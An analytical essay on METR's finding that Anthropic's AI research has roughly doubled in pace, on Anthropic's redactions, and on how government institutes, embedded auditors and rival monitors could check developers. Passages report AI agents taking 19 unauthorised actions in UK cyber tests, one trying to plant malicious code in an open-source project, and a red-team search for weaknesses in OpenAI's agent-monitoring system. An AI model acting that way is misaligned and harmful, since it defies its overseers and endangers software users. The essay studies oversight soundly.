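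METR's main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast AECI scores rose before and after October 2025. The table shows METR's results alongside figures from two of Anthropic's system cards, which are documents developers publish about a new model's abilities and risks.

| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier rate | Months of earlier progress made in a year |
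|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 system card | at least 1.5 | at least 18 |
| Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 | 20 |
| METR's main benchmark estimate | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5–2.8) | 23 (18–34) |
| METR's estimate with all developers' models included | 1.4 | 17 |
| METR's estimates under other analysis choices | 1.1–2.9 | 13–35 |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 (plausibly 1.3–3) | 24 (16–36) |

The 95% interval understates the uncertainty in the benchmark estimate. As Brinsa explains, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The range of 1.1 to 2.9 comes from changing an assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, and METR found that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. According to Bot Mutiny, METR suggested that the lower figure of 1.4 may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than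 other developers do.

The overall judgement also draws on evidence that the public can't see. Most, but not all, of the METR staff on the project accepted the judgement. It applies to well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a gradable result. METR was less sure about other kinds of work.

### Three different speed-ups

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. It attributed roughly 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but stressed the uncertainty of this estimate and thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. According to Brinsa, one Anthropic researcher told METR that some experiments used to go unrun because coding a single idea could take up to two days, and that staff now test many more ideas with AI's help. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on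 AI's share.

If Anthropic's pace of progress doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2 times the old rate. AI therefore makes progress 2/1.2, or about 1.7, times as fast as it would otherwise be. So Anthropic could be progressing twice as fast as it used to even if AI has not doubled the speed of its research.

The figures for a third quantity, staff productivity, are much higher. In informal emoji polls on Anthropic's Slack, staff said on average that the company's most capable model made them about 12 times as productive in October. That was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express. METR treated the poll result as very weak evidence.

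Even if the 12 were accurate, it wouldn't contradict METR's 2. Suppose AI speeds up 55% of the work behind a new model twelvefold, and the rest, such as waiting for training runs, takes as long as before. The whole process then takes half as long. If AI had sped up the same work only sixfold, the process would have been 1.8 times as fast, so doubling the staff's productivity from there would add only about 9% to the pace.

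### What Anthropic removed

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and METR could tell readers that information had been removed and whether the findings depended on it. METR could publish its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative for reaching them. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

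Much of the missing evidence was open to more than one interpretation, and researchers at both organizations were unsure how to fit it together. This makes the loss more serious, because another team could have read the same records and come to a different view. If the evidence had been a simple count, readers would only have had to trust METR to copy it correctly. METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

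Anthropic told METR that it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. In the statement carried by ETV Bharat, McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder, said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and said that Anthropic was still weighing the pros and cons.

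The safety argument is a reasonable one for keeping the evidence from rivals, since someone worried about an AI race shouldn't publish instructions for speeding it up. It is a much less convincing reason to keep the evidence from a second team that would accept the same confidentiality terms as METR. The commercial argument is weaker still from the public's point of view, because what is good for Anthropic's competitive position may not be good for anyone else.

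thezvi would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as the price of getting the report at all, and suggested that Congress should get the full version, by subpoena if necessary. Brinsa's objection is more about timing. A model can be helping to build its successor while outsiders are still studying the one before it. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4.

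None of this is crowding out, since outside analysts couldn't have read Anthropic's records even if METR had published nothing.

### What outsiders could learn without access

Several people had already tried to answer the question with public evidence. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several trends to each of four measures of AI capability and checked how well they predicted data held back from the fitting. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. But Epoch AI linked the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering and first appeared in 2024, so most of it probably came before the speed-up METR found.

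*My picture of the present in AI* estimated that AI was making research engineering about 1.4 times as fast at the start of 2026, and about 1.6 times as fast at OpenAI and Anthropic shortly before Anthropic announced Mythos. Engineering is only part of research, so this estimate implies a smaller effect on overall progress.

Public data couldn't show whether Anthropic's acceleration would last. As thezvi points out, the models Anthropic had released were consistent with a single jump when Mythos arrived, followed by progress at the old pace. The unreleased models made a lasting change look more likely. The difference matters for forecasts because a one-off jump worth six months of progress leaves a company six months ahead of its old trend two years later, while a doubled pace puts it two years ahead.

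### Why so many people changed their minds

thezvi wrote that the assessment led many people to expect powerful AI sooner, and was surprised that it was news to them. The Opus 5.5 system card had come out only six weeks earlier. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who writes about AI timelines, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who wasn't describing her own project, concluded from the report and Anthropic's safety policy that the company seemed to have crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

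People may have trusted METR more than Anthropic, or METR may have given them new data. Two hypothetical readers show how to separate these explanations. Both initially estimate that Anthropic's pace is 1.2 times its old rate, with a standard deviation of half a doubling. The Haiku 5.5 card then gives 1.7, with an ordinary error of a quarter of a doubling. The first reader takes this at face value, while the second suspects a bias in either direction, with a standard deviation of a full doubling. METR then publishes 1.9, which both readers trust. Because METR used much of the same data as the card, its figure replaces the card's rather than counting as a second independent estimate.

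| Reader | At first | After the Haiku 5.5 card | After METR's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts Anthropic's figures | 1.2 | 1.59 | 1.73 |
| Suspects Anthropic's figures | 1.2 | 1.28 | 1.73 |

When METR publishes, the suspicious reader changes her beliefs more than three times as much as the other reader does. About 70% of her change comes from trusting METR more than Anthropic, and 30% comes from the additional data.

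Many people distrusted Anthropic's figures. In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* judged it very unlikely that AI was as useful to Anthropic as having its staff do everything four times as fast. That seems a sensible reaction to a claim based on how productive people feel. But the Haiku 5.5 card's figure of 1.7 came from benchmark scores, and Infobae reports that METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. Readers who dismissed the benchmark trend because they distrusted the staff surveys were ignoring the better evidence.

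The best evidence that the data mattered is that most of METR's own researchers changed their minds after seeing Anthropic's records. They hadn't expected a large acceleration, because they thought diminishing returns and the dependence on computing power would probably prevent one. Respect for METR can't explain why they changed their minds. However, most of the records that persuaded them are missing from the public report, so other people still have to trust METR to accept its conclusion.

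Some people may also have been reacting to METR's conclusion about the cause of the acceleration. An acceleration caused by hiring would fade once hiring slowed, but one caused by AI could reinforce itself. METR also found no major bottleneck likely to stop further progress within 12 months, although it had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times and wasn't confident. A reader who had already accepted the 1.7 could therefore still move her forecasts earlier. This conclusion wasn't entirely new either. thezvi quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd, based on Anthropic's automation data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027.

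Trust in METR probably explains a good part of the reaction, but it's hard to say how much because nobody seems to have collected forecasts from the same people before and after each system card and again after METR's report. If METR is wrong and the true figure is 1.3, those who moved from 1.2 to 2 went from being 0.1 too low to being 0.7 too high, and they now all share the same error.

### Does Anthropic investigate less?

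Developers need their own measurements regardless of what METR publishes. METR's two reviews of Anthropic's risk reports give some idea of how the company's research changed during 2026.

METR thought the February report's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. The survey had problems with its sample and framing, and Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". The report also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research dramatically before it automated the whole process. METR still agreed that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low, because later evidence, including its own evaluations, suggested that Opus 4.6 couldn't do that research. It recommended a larger survey with more detailed answers, and asked Anthropic to report other evidence that could give earlier warning.

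By August, according to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic was reporting that AI made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. The company was less confident in this than before because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate, meaning that they no longer registered further improvement.

A private version of the report was more worrying. Brinsa reports that its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

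Anthropic's wording was true, since 1.97 is less than 2, but readers of the public version couldn't tell how close the estimate was to 2. In the model of a joint slowdown, learning that a situation is close to a tipping point makes further research more valuable, so leaving out how close the estimate was could have discouraged some readers from looking further. The omission also meant that anyone who lowered the public figure, assuming Anthropic would exaggerate its progress, was adjusting it in the wrong direction.

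METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. METR also considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Anthropic published several other internal measures in 2026:

| Published | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| June | Code merged per engineer | 8 times as much as in earlier years |
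| June | Success on the hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks | 76% in May, up 50 percentage points in six months |
| June | How much a model speeds up training code | About 3-fold in May 2025, 52-fold in April 2026 |
| September | R&D Automation Index, the share of AI research that Claude "leads" | Under 1% in February, 26% in August |

The first three appeared around the time of Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which warned that the eightfold rise in code almost certainly overstated the productivity gain. Tom's Hardware pointed out that the figures were self-reported and unaudited, and that they came out days after Anthropic filed to go public. The index comes from Anthropic's September post on measuring the pace of AI development, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

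These measures vary in quality, but there is no sign that Anthropic did less of its own research as METR's work expanded. METR may have encouraged Anthropic to do more. METR asked for better leading indicators in May, and Anthropic published its index in September. The timing is only suggestive, because Anthropic had other reasons to measure automation, including its own safety policy.

The assessment itself provides clearer evidence. METR worked most closely with two researchers who it believed knew more than anyone else at Anthropic about measuring this kind of acceleration. The researchers spent substantial time collecting and analysing data for the project. Some of that work might not have happened otherwise, but it may also have taken time from other studies they would have done.

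Publishing internal measures can also lead to more research elsewhere. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used the eightfold rise in code to estimate how much more a researcher at Anthropic could accomplish. Assuming that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, he got a factor above 2 from coding agents alone in every economic model he tried. Others at METR disagreed, and the estimate would fall if much of the extra code was padding. Outsiders could have made the same calculation and could argue about it because Anthropic had published the eightfold figure.

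McCandlish said on 5 November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where the company stood against its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous capabilities. If that analysis agrees with METR's, it will support METR's conclusions less than it appears to, because both will have drawn on the same records.

### How much METR depends on Anthropic

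METR took no payment for the assessment. Anthropic gave it free tokens, the units by which developers measure and charge for use of their models, and METR used them mostly to analyse data. Free tokens are useful to an organization that runs so many tests, but METR has raised enough from donors that it could presumably buy many if Anthropic stopped providing them.

METR couldn't buy the access it needed. Between October 2025 and November 2026, it published eight assessments, reviews and security tests of Anthropic's models and systems, and several of them required the company's cooperation. METR has also worked with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on pilot risk assessments, and it lists its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 as a partnership. A developer unhappy with METR's conclusions could decline the next request.

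Anthropic doesn't appear to have done this. METR published its criticism of the February report in May, and by August its staff were studying some of the company's most sensitive records. In November, when Anthropic was planning to sell shares later that month, METR reported that the company's public risk report had understated the acceleration. This is good evidence that METR can publish unwelcome findings, but it covers only one developer over a few months. McCandlish also said planning for the assessment began earlier in the year, so Anthropic may have committed to it before seeing the criticism.

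METR's dependence on Anthropic for access might have more effect on what it asks to see. METR didn't ask to test the unreleased models, though doing so would have given it scores of its own. It may have had an innocent reason, such as a shortage of time, but a wish to stay on good terms with Anthropic would have led to the same result, and outsiders can't tell which it was.

METR also depended on Anthropic for its main measure, AECI. Todd couldn't get a clear explanation of how AECI differs from Epoch AI's index. His best guess is that AECI has more coding and agentic tasks, while mathematics has more influence on Epoch AI's index at the top end. This difference could affect the results. If a company's rate of progress doubled in coding but stayed the same in mathematics, a simple weighted average of 70% coding and 30% mathematics would show progress at 1.7 times the old rate. With the weights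 reversed, it would show 1.3 times. Both results would be accurate, but they would measure different things. Todd thinks coding matters more for AI that speeds up AI research, which is a reasonable argument for using AECI.

An error in Anthropic's scores would affect METR's estimate, Anthropic's own analysis and every forecast based on either. METR might notice such an error if the scores conflicted with the interviews or the records of training efficiency, but that evidence also came from Anthropic.

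It isn't obvious which way Anthropic would want to sway the result. A finding of fast progress would please investors and support Amodei's case for an industry-wide slowdown, while a finding of slow progress would keep the company further from its own safety thresholds.

If Anthropic releases Models 2, 3 and 4, independent groups could run the public benchmarks on them and check the company's scores, on which the 1.9 figure is based, but they still wouldn't know how much of the acceleration was due to AI.

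## Government testing, required audits and rival monitors

Governments can check what developers say about themselves better than most outsiders can, because they can ask for access that isn't for sale and pass laws that require it. But they can also read METR's reports for free, so they have the same reason as anyone else not to pay for their own investigations.

### Who still runs tests

The UK's AI Security Institute spends £66 million a year and has more than 100 technical staff. It tests leading models before and after release, and its tests include how well the models can do AI research on their own. It informs British policymakers and allied governments. In October 2026 the British government promised the institute another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) also lists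 £40 million for a new unit to investigate incidents involving rogue AI agents.

FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that the American equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years. METR raised seven times as much in six months. Even so, CAISI announced in May 2026 that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often gave it versions with weakened safeguards so it could see what the models were capable of.

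The British and American governments can both read METR's work, but Britain is spending more on its own tests while America has kept its spending flat. So METR probably isn't the main influence on either budget. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress that CAISI needs more money partly because the people it wants to hire could earn much more in industry.

The US government has also become less open about what it finds. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that the centre's staff were reporting to the White House, that it had no permanent leader and that it had stopped publishing its research. Results that an agency keeps private won't crowd out anyone else's research, but they also can't help anyone outside the government to check METR's work.

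European governments' testing overlaps with METR's. The AI Security Institute helps fund METR and based the doubling time it published in 2026 on METR's data. METR also has a small contract to advise the European AI Office on how to assess the risk of losing control of AI. A government that hires METR is still investigating, but a flaw in METR's methods could end up in the government's own findings.

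Even a well-funded institute depends on developers for access to their models. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic didn't let the AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. A few weeks earlier, the institute had reported 19 unauthorised actions in its cyber tests, 17 of them by the previous model, Mythos 5. In one case, an agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project.

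The timing raises an unproven suspicion that Anthropic was punishing the institute for an embarrassing finding. Anthropic had already paused some external cyber evaluations, and it was limiting Mythos 5.1 to selected American organisations. That limit can't be the whole explanation, because the institute had tested Mythos 5 under a similar one. Whatever the reason, any ally that relies on the institute also lost the chance to learn about the model before its release.

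Company funding seems a smaller worry. According to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, OpenAI pledged £5.6 million to the institute's Alignment Project, which funds research into making AI act as intended. That is less than a tenth of what the institute spends in a year, and it doesn't pay for testing OpenAI's models.

### Testing once and sharing the results

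Most countries have nothing like Britain's institute. The International AI Safety Report is an obvious substitute, since it is free to read and about 30 countries nominate advisers to it. It mostly reviews other people's evidence, though, so a ministry has to work out how many separate sources support a claim. Suppose a review cites three estimates, each with a precision (inverse variance) of 4. If they are independent, their combined precision is 12. If two of them are new fits to the data behind the third, the combined precision might still be about 4, and a ministry that assumed 12 would underestimate its expected squared error by a factor of three.

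One argument for sharing tests is that it saves money. If 30 countries each spent what Britain does, the total would be about £2 billion a year. Scale AI's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI*, an announcement from February 2025, says developers could test a model once and share the results with a network of government institutes, and that governments would otherwise have to build their own testing systems, slowly and at great expense. Scale sells testing, so it has an interest in this argument. Meta, which develops AI models, bought 49% of Scale later that year.

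Developers save effort too. *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* reports Anthropic's complaint that working with METR took significant science and engineering support, and notes that sharing unreleased models makes leaks more likely. Simply letting an evaluator use a model seems unlikely to be difficult, as the essay also suggests, but the burden is much greater when evaluators need internal records and staff time.

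The case for repeating tests is that different people notice different problems. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) makes a similar point, that outside evaluators bring specialised knowledge and can think of new ways to probe a system.

Going back to the lone analyst's example, suppose there are ten governments that don't care about matching each other. Testing costs 0.04 per unit of precision, and each government that tests gets 5 units. They share all their results and average them, and their errors are independent.

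| Governments that test | Total cost | Expected squared error | Added if one tester has a hidden bias of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

Adding a second tester removes three-quarters of the damage caused by a biased one, and the group still spends 80% less than if everyone tested. If two testers disagree, nobody can tell from the results alone which is wrong, but a third tester's results can show which is the outlier. So it makes sense for most countries to rely on others' tests, as long as two or three actually test separately.

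Sharing the test itself, and not just the results, weakens this protection. In October 2026 Scale published DualChem, a chemistry benchmark made in partnership with the American centre, which FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) calls by a new acronym, CAISSI. The benchmark should help government agencies judge how risky a model is in chemistry. If they all use it, they will miss any risks it doesn't test for.

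### Who chooses the auditor

Several proposals would make outside checks a routine part of AI development. In Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026), Miles Brundage, founder of the nonprofit AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, compares these checks to safety testing for vacuum cleaners. Buyers can trust that the battery won't catch fire because an independent laboratory has tested it against a strict standard.

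AI doesn't have standards of that quality yet. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is hard to know whether a test result means much outside the settings in which evaluators tried the model. METR staff helped write AEF-1, a standard for the independence, access and openness of outside evaluations, but it doesn't establish which tests predict danger. An official certificate could therefore lead people to stop investigating before anyone knows how to test models well.

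The EU has the strongest legal powers of the arrangements here. Its AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and the Commission can request access to the model, including its source code. As passed in 2024, the Act made these powers enforceable from August 2026. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* notes that the accompanying code of practice sets out when developers need an independent assessment.

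America has mostly relied on voluntary promises. In the White House accord of September 2026, six companies pledged to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. According to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), the plans for outside evaluators left open how to fund them, what access they would get and whom they would report to.

Anthropic has gone further than the accord requires. Amodei proposed in September that evaluators work inside AI companies, and on 15 October Anthropic gave six METR employees laptops, office space and access broadly comparable to that of its own risk teams, as CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports. It has also named the consulting firm Accenture as an embedded evaluator. The last column of the table is inferred from the models.

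| Arrangement | Who chooses the assessor | Who pays | Who sees the evidence | Do others have more or less reason to look? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU evaluation | The Commission | The Commission | Its staff and appointed experts | Less, if it publishes a precise verdict; more, if it publishes data they can use |
| White House accord | The company | Not settled | Not settled | Less, if people mistake a promise for a result |
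| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR's donors | Six METR staff | Less for a second monitor, unless METR reports something worrying or publishes useful data |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Accenture's team | Little change, if readers doubt its independence |

METR's new terms are much better than those for its assessment of Anthropic's acceleration, which let the company remove any non-public information. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, says Anthropic can now ask METR to remove only narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. METR can also say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. The architectural details that Anthropic can still ask to have removed might include some of the best evidence about why its research is speeding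 up.

Not every evaluator gets these terms. Anthropic has three tiers of evaluators, and METR was the only organisation in the top tier when Anthropic announced them. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but can publish without permission. In the bottom tier, groups such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's consent to publish. If Anthropic withheld consent only for unfavourable reviews, the published ones would be too reassuring overall, even if each was accurate.

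Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the inspectors whom regulators station inside large banks. But METR is at Anthropic by invitation, while banks can't remove their inspectors. People who share an office with the staff they assess may also start to adopt the staff's views.

Accenture has a more obvious conflict of interest. Anthropic will pay it directly, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture's position is similar to a credit rating agency's, although only one customer would be looking for a favorable opinion.

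OpenAI has also promised embedded evaluators. In October it fired three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information, but two of them believe the real reason was how they communicated with outside evaluators. CNBC reports that OpenAI disputed their account and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. Even if OpenAI is right, staff who worry about being fired may tell evaluators less, and evaluators with full access to records still need people to explain them.

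California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models, and would have given certified developers some protection from lawsuits. A developer that can choose its certifier may choose a lenient one. The legal protection would also give companies a reason to want the certificate even if nobody believed it, much as capital rules created demand for credit ratings. AB 1405, from the same year, proposed that AI auditors enrol with a state agency, which would take reports of misconduct. That could expose bad auditors, but auditors would still depend on the companies that hire them. Both bills may have changed since then.

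The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* lists Illinois's SB 315 among the transparency bills Anthropic has backed, but reports that Amodei no longer thinks such laws are enough. He wants qualified third parties to test models for four kinds of risk, including automated AI research, and a government agency to have the power to block or withdraw dangerous models.

Transparency laws and required tests could have opposite effects on private research. If developers have to disclose facts about their models, outsiders can investigate more easily, so c falls and they do more research. Requiring developers to pass an official test improves the public estimate, so τy rises and outsiders do less. A law that required both an audit and publication of the data behind it would be less likely to leave the auditor as the only investigator.

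### When a second monitor helps

METR staff have said in an online discussion that they don't want to discourage people from starting rival evaluators, and that developers' reluctance to share access is a bigger obstacle than METR's capacity. Haggstrom's *The situation we are in* quotes a statement that METR and similar groups are "woefully under-resourced" and get more requests from companies and governments than they can handle. So a rival wouldn't have to take work away from METR. But it might struggle to get funding or access if donors and developers think METR's work is enough.

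How much a rival monitor adds depends on where it gets its evidence. In the main model with α at 0.5, the price at 0.01 and public precision at 4, each party buys 2 units of private precision and the mean squared error is 0.18. Adding a second, equally accurate public monitor doubles public precision to 8 if the two monitors' errors are independent. Everyone then stops investigating privately, but the mean squared error still falls to 0.125.

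If the two monitors share half of the variance in their errors, perhaps because both use Anthropic's benchmark scores, public precision rises only to 5.3. Everyone still stops investigating, and the parties' error rises to about 0.19, slightly higher than with one monitor, even though they know exactly how much the monitors overlap. In this example, a second monitor improves accuracy only if the two share less than 44% of their error variance.

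A rival can still catch a monitor that misreads or misreports the evidence. Suppose one monitor has a bias of 1, and readers become suspicious when the average gap between the two is twice what chance would typically produce. This takes two reports if the monitors' errors are independent, but only one if half the error variance is shared, because the shared part affects both monitors equally and cancels out of the gap. But a bias in the company's records also affects both equally, so comparing the two monitors would never reveal it.

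Putting a second organisation inside Anthropic would protect the public better against a captured METR than against bad data from Anthropic. In October 2026 METR described a similar arrangement, in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. They found several new ones. The two could correct each other's reasoning, but they were studying the same system with the same permission from OpenAI.

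A rival monitor needs evidence from outside a developer's records to find errors in them. Chan and colleagues suggest that outside groups use public sources to estimate how many researchers a developer has and how it divides its computing power. Those estimates would be rough, but a developer couldn't distort them just by changing its own records. Government tests of released models could provide a similar check.

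### What the remedies would cost

Going by the models, there seem to be several ways to keep a useful monitor without losing everyone else's research. The next table starts from the same example, with a public precision of 4. It leaves out the monitors' own costs because nobody has a good way to express them on the model's scale.

| Remedy | Mean squared error | Added by a hidden bias of 1 in the first monitor | Research cost per party, whoever pays |
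|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.18 | 0.64 | 0.02 |
| Publish tools that cut the price of research to 0.0039 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Subsidise 69% of the price of research | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Second monitor with independent evidence | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Second monitor that shares half the error variance | 0.19 | 0.25, or 1.00 if the bias is in evidence they share | 0 |

Publishing data and methods looks like the most cost-effective option, and there is some evidence that other groups will use them. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes a public dataset of AI behaviours that can undermine a test. The AI Security Institute has already used it to see how reliably different monitoring systems detect such behaviour. The institute also lets anyone use its testing software, Inspect. The main drawback is that developers can train on published tasks, which would make those tasks useless as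 a test. The figures in the table are also too optimistic if flaws in the tools lead everyone who uses them to make the same mistakes.

A subsidy works slightly better in the model but costs more. It has to cover 69% of the price to get each party back to the 10 units it would buy without a monitor. This raises the group's total loss from 0.11 to 0.14, so it isn't worthwhile for the group alone. It becomes worthwhile once the harm to outsiders, k, is above about 0.3 per unit of squared error, and for AI k is probably higher than that. The harder problem is making sure the money pays for new evidence rather than for 20 groups to run the same easy benchmark.

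Paying someone to replicate a particular study is easier to supervise. METR said in 2025 that each of its three main lines of work could use about $5 million in the following year, which gives a rough idea of what a serious replication might cost. If the replicators publish their results, they act as a second monitor. A replication that reuses METR's tasks would probably fall near the last row of the table, while one with new tasks and new human timings would be closer to the row above. The second kind duplicates more work, which is also why it would tell us more.

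Tech Policy Press warns that many assessors are so small that money from the companies they assess could threaten their objectivity. A donor or a government can pay for a replication without that problem, though a government that wants to promote its own AI industry might not be neutral either.

Giving a second team access to a developer's records raises the risk of a leak. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved can know about an unreleased model, and they discuss it by codename. These rules protect the developer but limit how many METR staff can check the work. In 2026 attackers stole a key that METR used for public models, and later searched its public systems for weaknesses. METR believes the attackers saw nothing sensitive.

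The risk of a leak could still be worth taking. If k is 5, a second monitor with independent evidence lowers the total loss, including harm to outsiders, from 1.01 to 0.69. If the extra team adds a 2% chance of a leak, the leak would have to cause a loss of about 16 to cancel this benefit, as much as if everyone misjudged the pace of AI by 1.7 doublings a year. But if the team shares half of its error variance with METR, the total loss rises slightly, to 1.03, and the only reason left to accept a leak risk is that the team might catch METR being dishonest or careless. A second team at Anthropic should therefore run its own tests on the unreleased models, which METR didn't do, rather than just reread the records.

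Stating uncertainty fully takes almost no extra work. Suppose a monitor claims a precision of 4, but its true precision is 2 because its confidence interval omits uncertainty about its choice of tasks. Readers who believe the claim do 2 units of their own research, and their mean squared error is 0.34. If the monitor discloses the uncertainty, they do 6 units and the error falls to 0.14. Even counting the extra research, the group's loss falls from 0.19 to 0.13.

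A monitor could also help by understating its precision. If its precision is 4 but it claims only 2, readers again buy 6 units, and their error is 0.10 instead of 0.18. The group's loss stays at 0.11, and outsiders are better off. This probably wouldn't work for long, since readers would notice that the monitor was right more often than it claimed and start to discount its warnings about its own precision.

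Monitors may be reluctant to sound unsure when donors and journalists prefer a clear answer. METR did give a wide range for Anthropic's acceleration, but the headlines read "about twice as fast".
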